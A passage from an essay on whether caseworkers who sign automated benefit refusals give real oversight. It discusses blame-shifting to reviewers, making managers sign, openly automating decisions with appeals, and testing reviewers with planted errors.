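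But Stephan signed under threat of criminal penalties and still didn't read what he signed. Two studies of bail judges suggest that having a reason to avoid blame isn't quite the same as having a reason to be careful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct barely changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. One explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge if the defendant later commits a crime. A nervous caseworker could likewise decide that it is safest to follow the program's recommendation.

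Requiring a signature also doesn't give the caseworker more time or authority. Reading all 200 of the office's monthly refusals would take about 67 hours. A caseworker with ten hours could read 30, which would include about six of the 40 wrong ones. The other 34 would go out under the caseworker's name, however conscientious the caseworker was. Punishing the caseworker for those errors wouldn't prevent them, and would make the caseworker a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the managers who set the workload.

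This is a good argument against making the caseworker sign, but not against requiring a signature. The manager who chose the cut-off and decides how many caseworkers to employ could sign the refusals instead. Claimants would still have someone to hold responsible, and that person could actually reduce the number of mistakes. The manager would be answerable for how the office decides claims, but couldn't say why a particular person's claim failed.

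### Admitting that nobody looked

If the caseworker approves everything unread, the office could remove the step and tell claimants that a program decided. The strongest argument for this is that the same claims would be refused as before, but the office could no longer use the caseworker to avoid the legal safeguards for automated decisions, such as the right to contest the result before a human. Claimants would also know that nobody had considered their circumstances, which would help them decide whether to appeal.

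The benefit depends heavily on how many people appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to challenge its denials. At that rate, two of the office's 40 wrongly refused claimants would appeal each month. If an honest letter and a simple form raised the rate to 25%, ten would appeal. A careful appeal reviewer could then correct more mistakes than the supervisor, who reads one refusal in five and catches eight.

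People who are ill or read poorly may be the least likely to appeal, so openly automating decisions could leave the worst cases uncorrected. It may also be illegal in the EU, unless an exception to the ban on solely automated decisions applies.

Before abolishing the job, the office should also plant errors in the cases to check whether the caseworker catches nothing. The software testers who approved most of the dangerous commands still stopped about one in seven. A caseworker who did as well would stop five or six wrong refusals a month, and removing that caseworker would be a loss unless appeals corrected at least that many.

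The office could openly automate the simple comparisons and give its caseworkers enough time to decide the claims that need discretion, along the lines of Green's proposal. Agarwal and colleagues would similarly divide X-rays between radiologists and the AI. Some unusual claims would still end up in the automated group, so caseworkers would have to spend some of their time hearing appeals.
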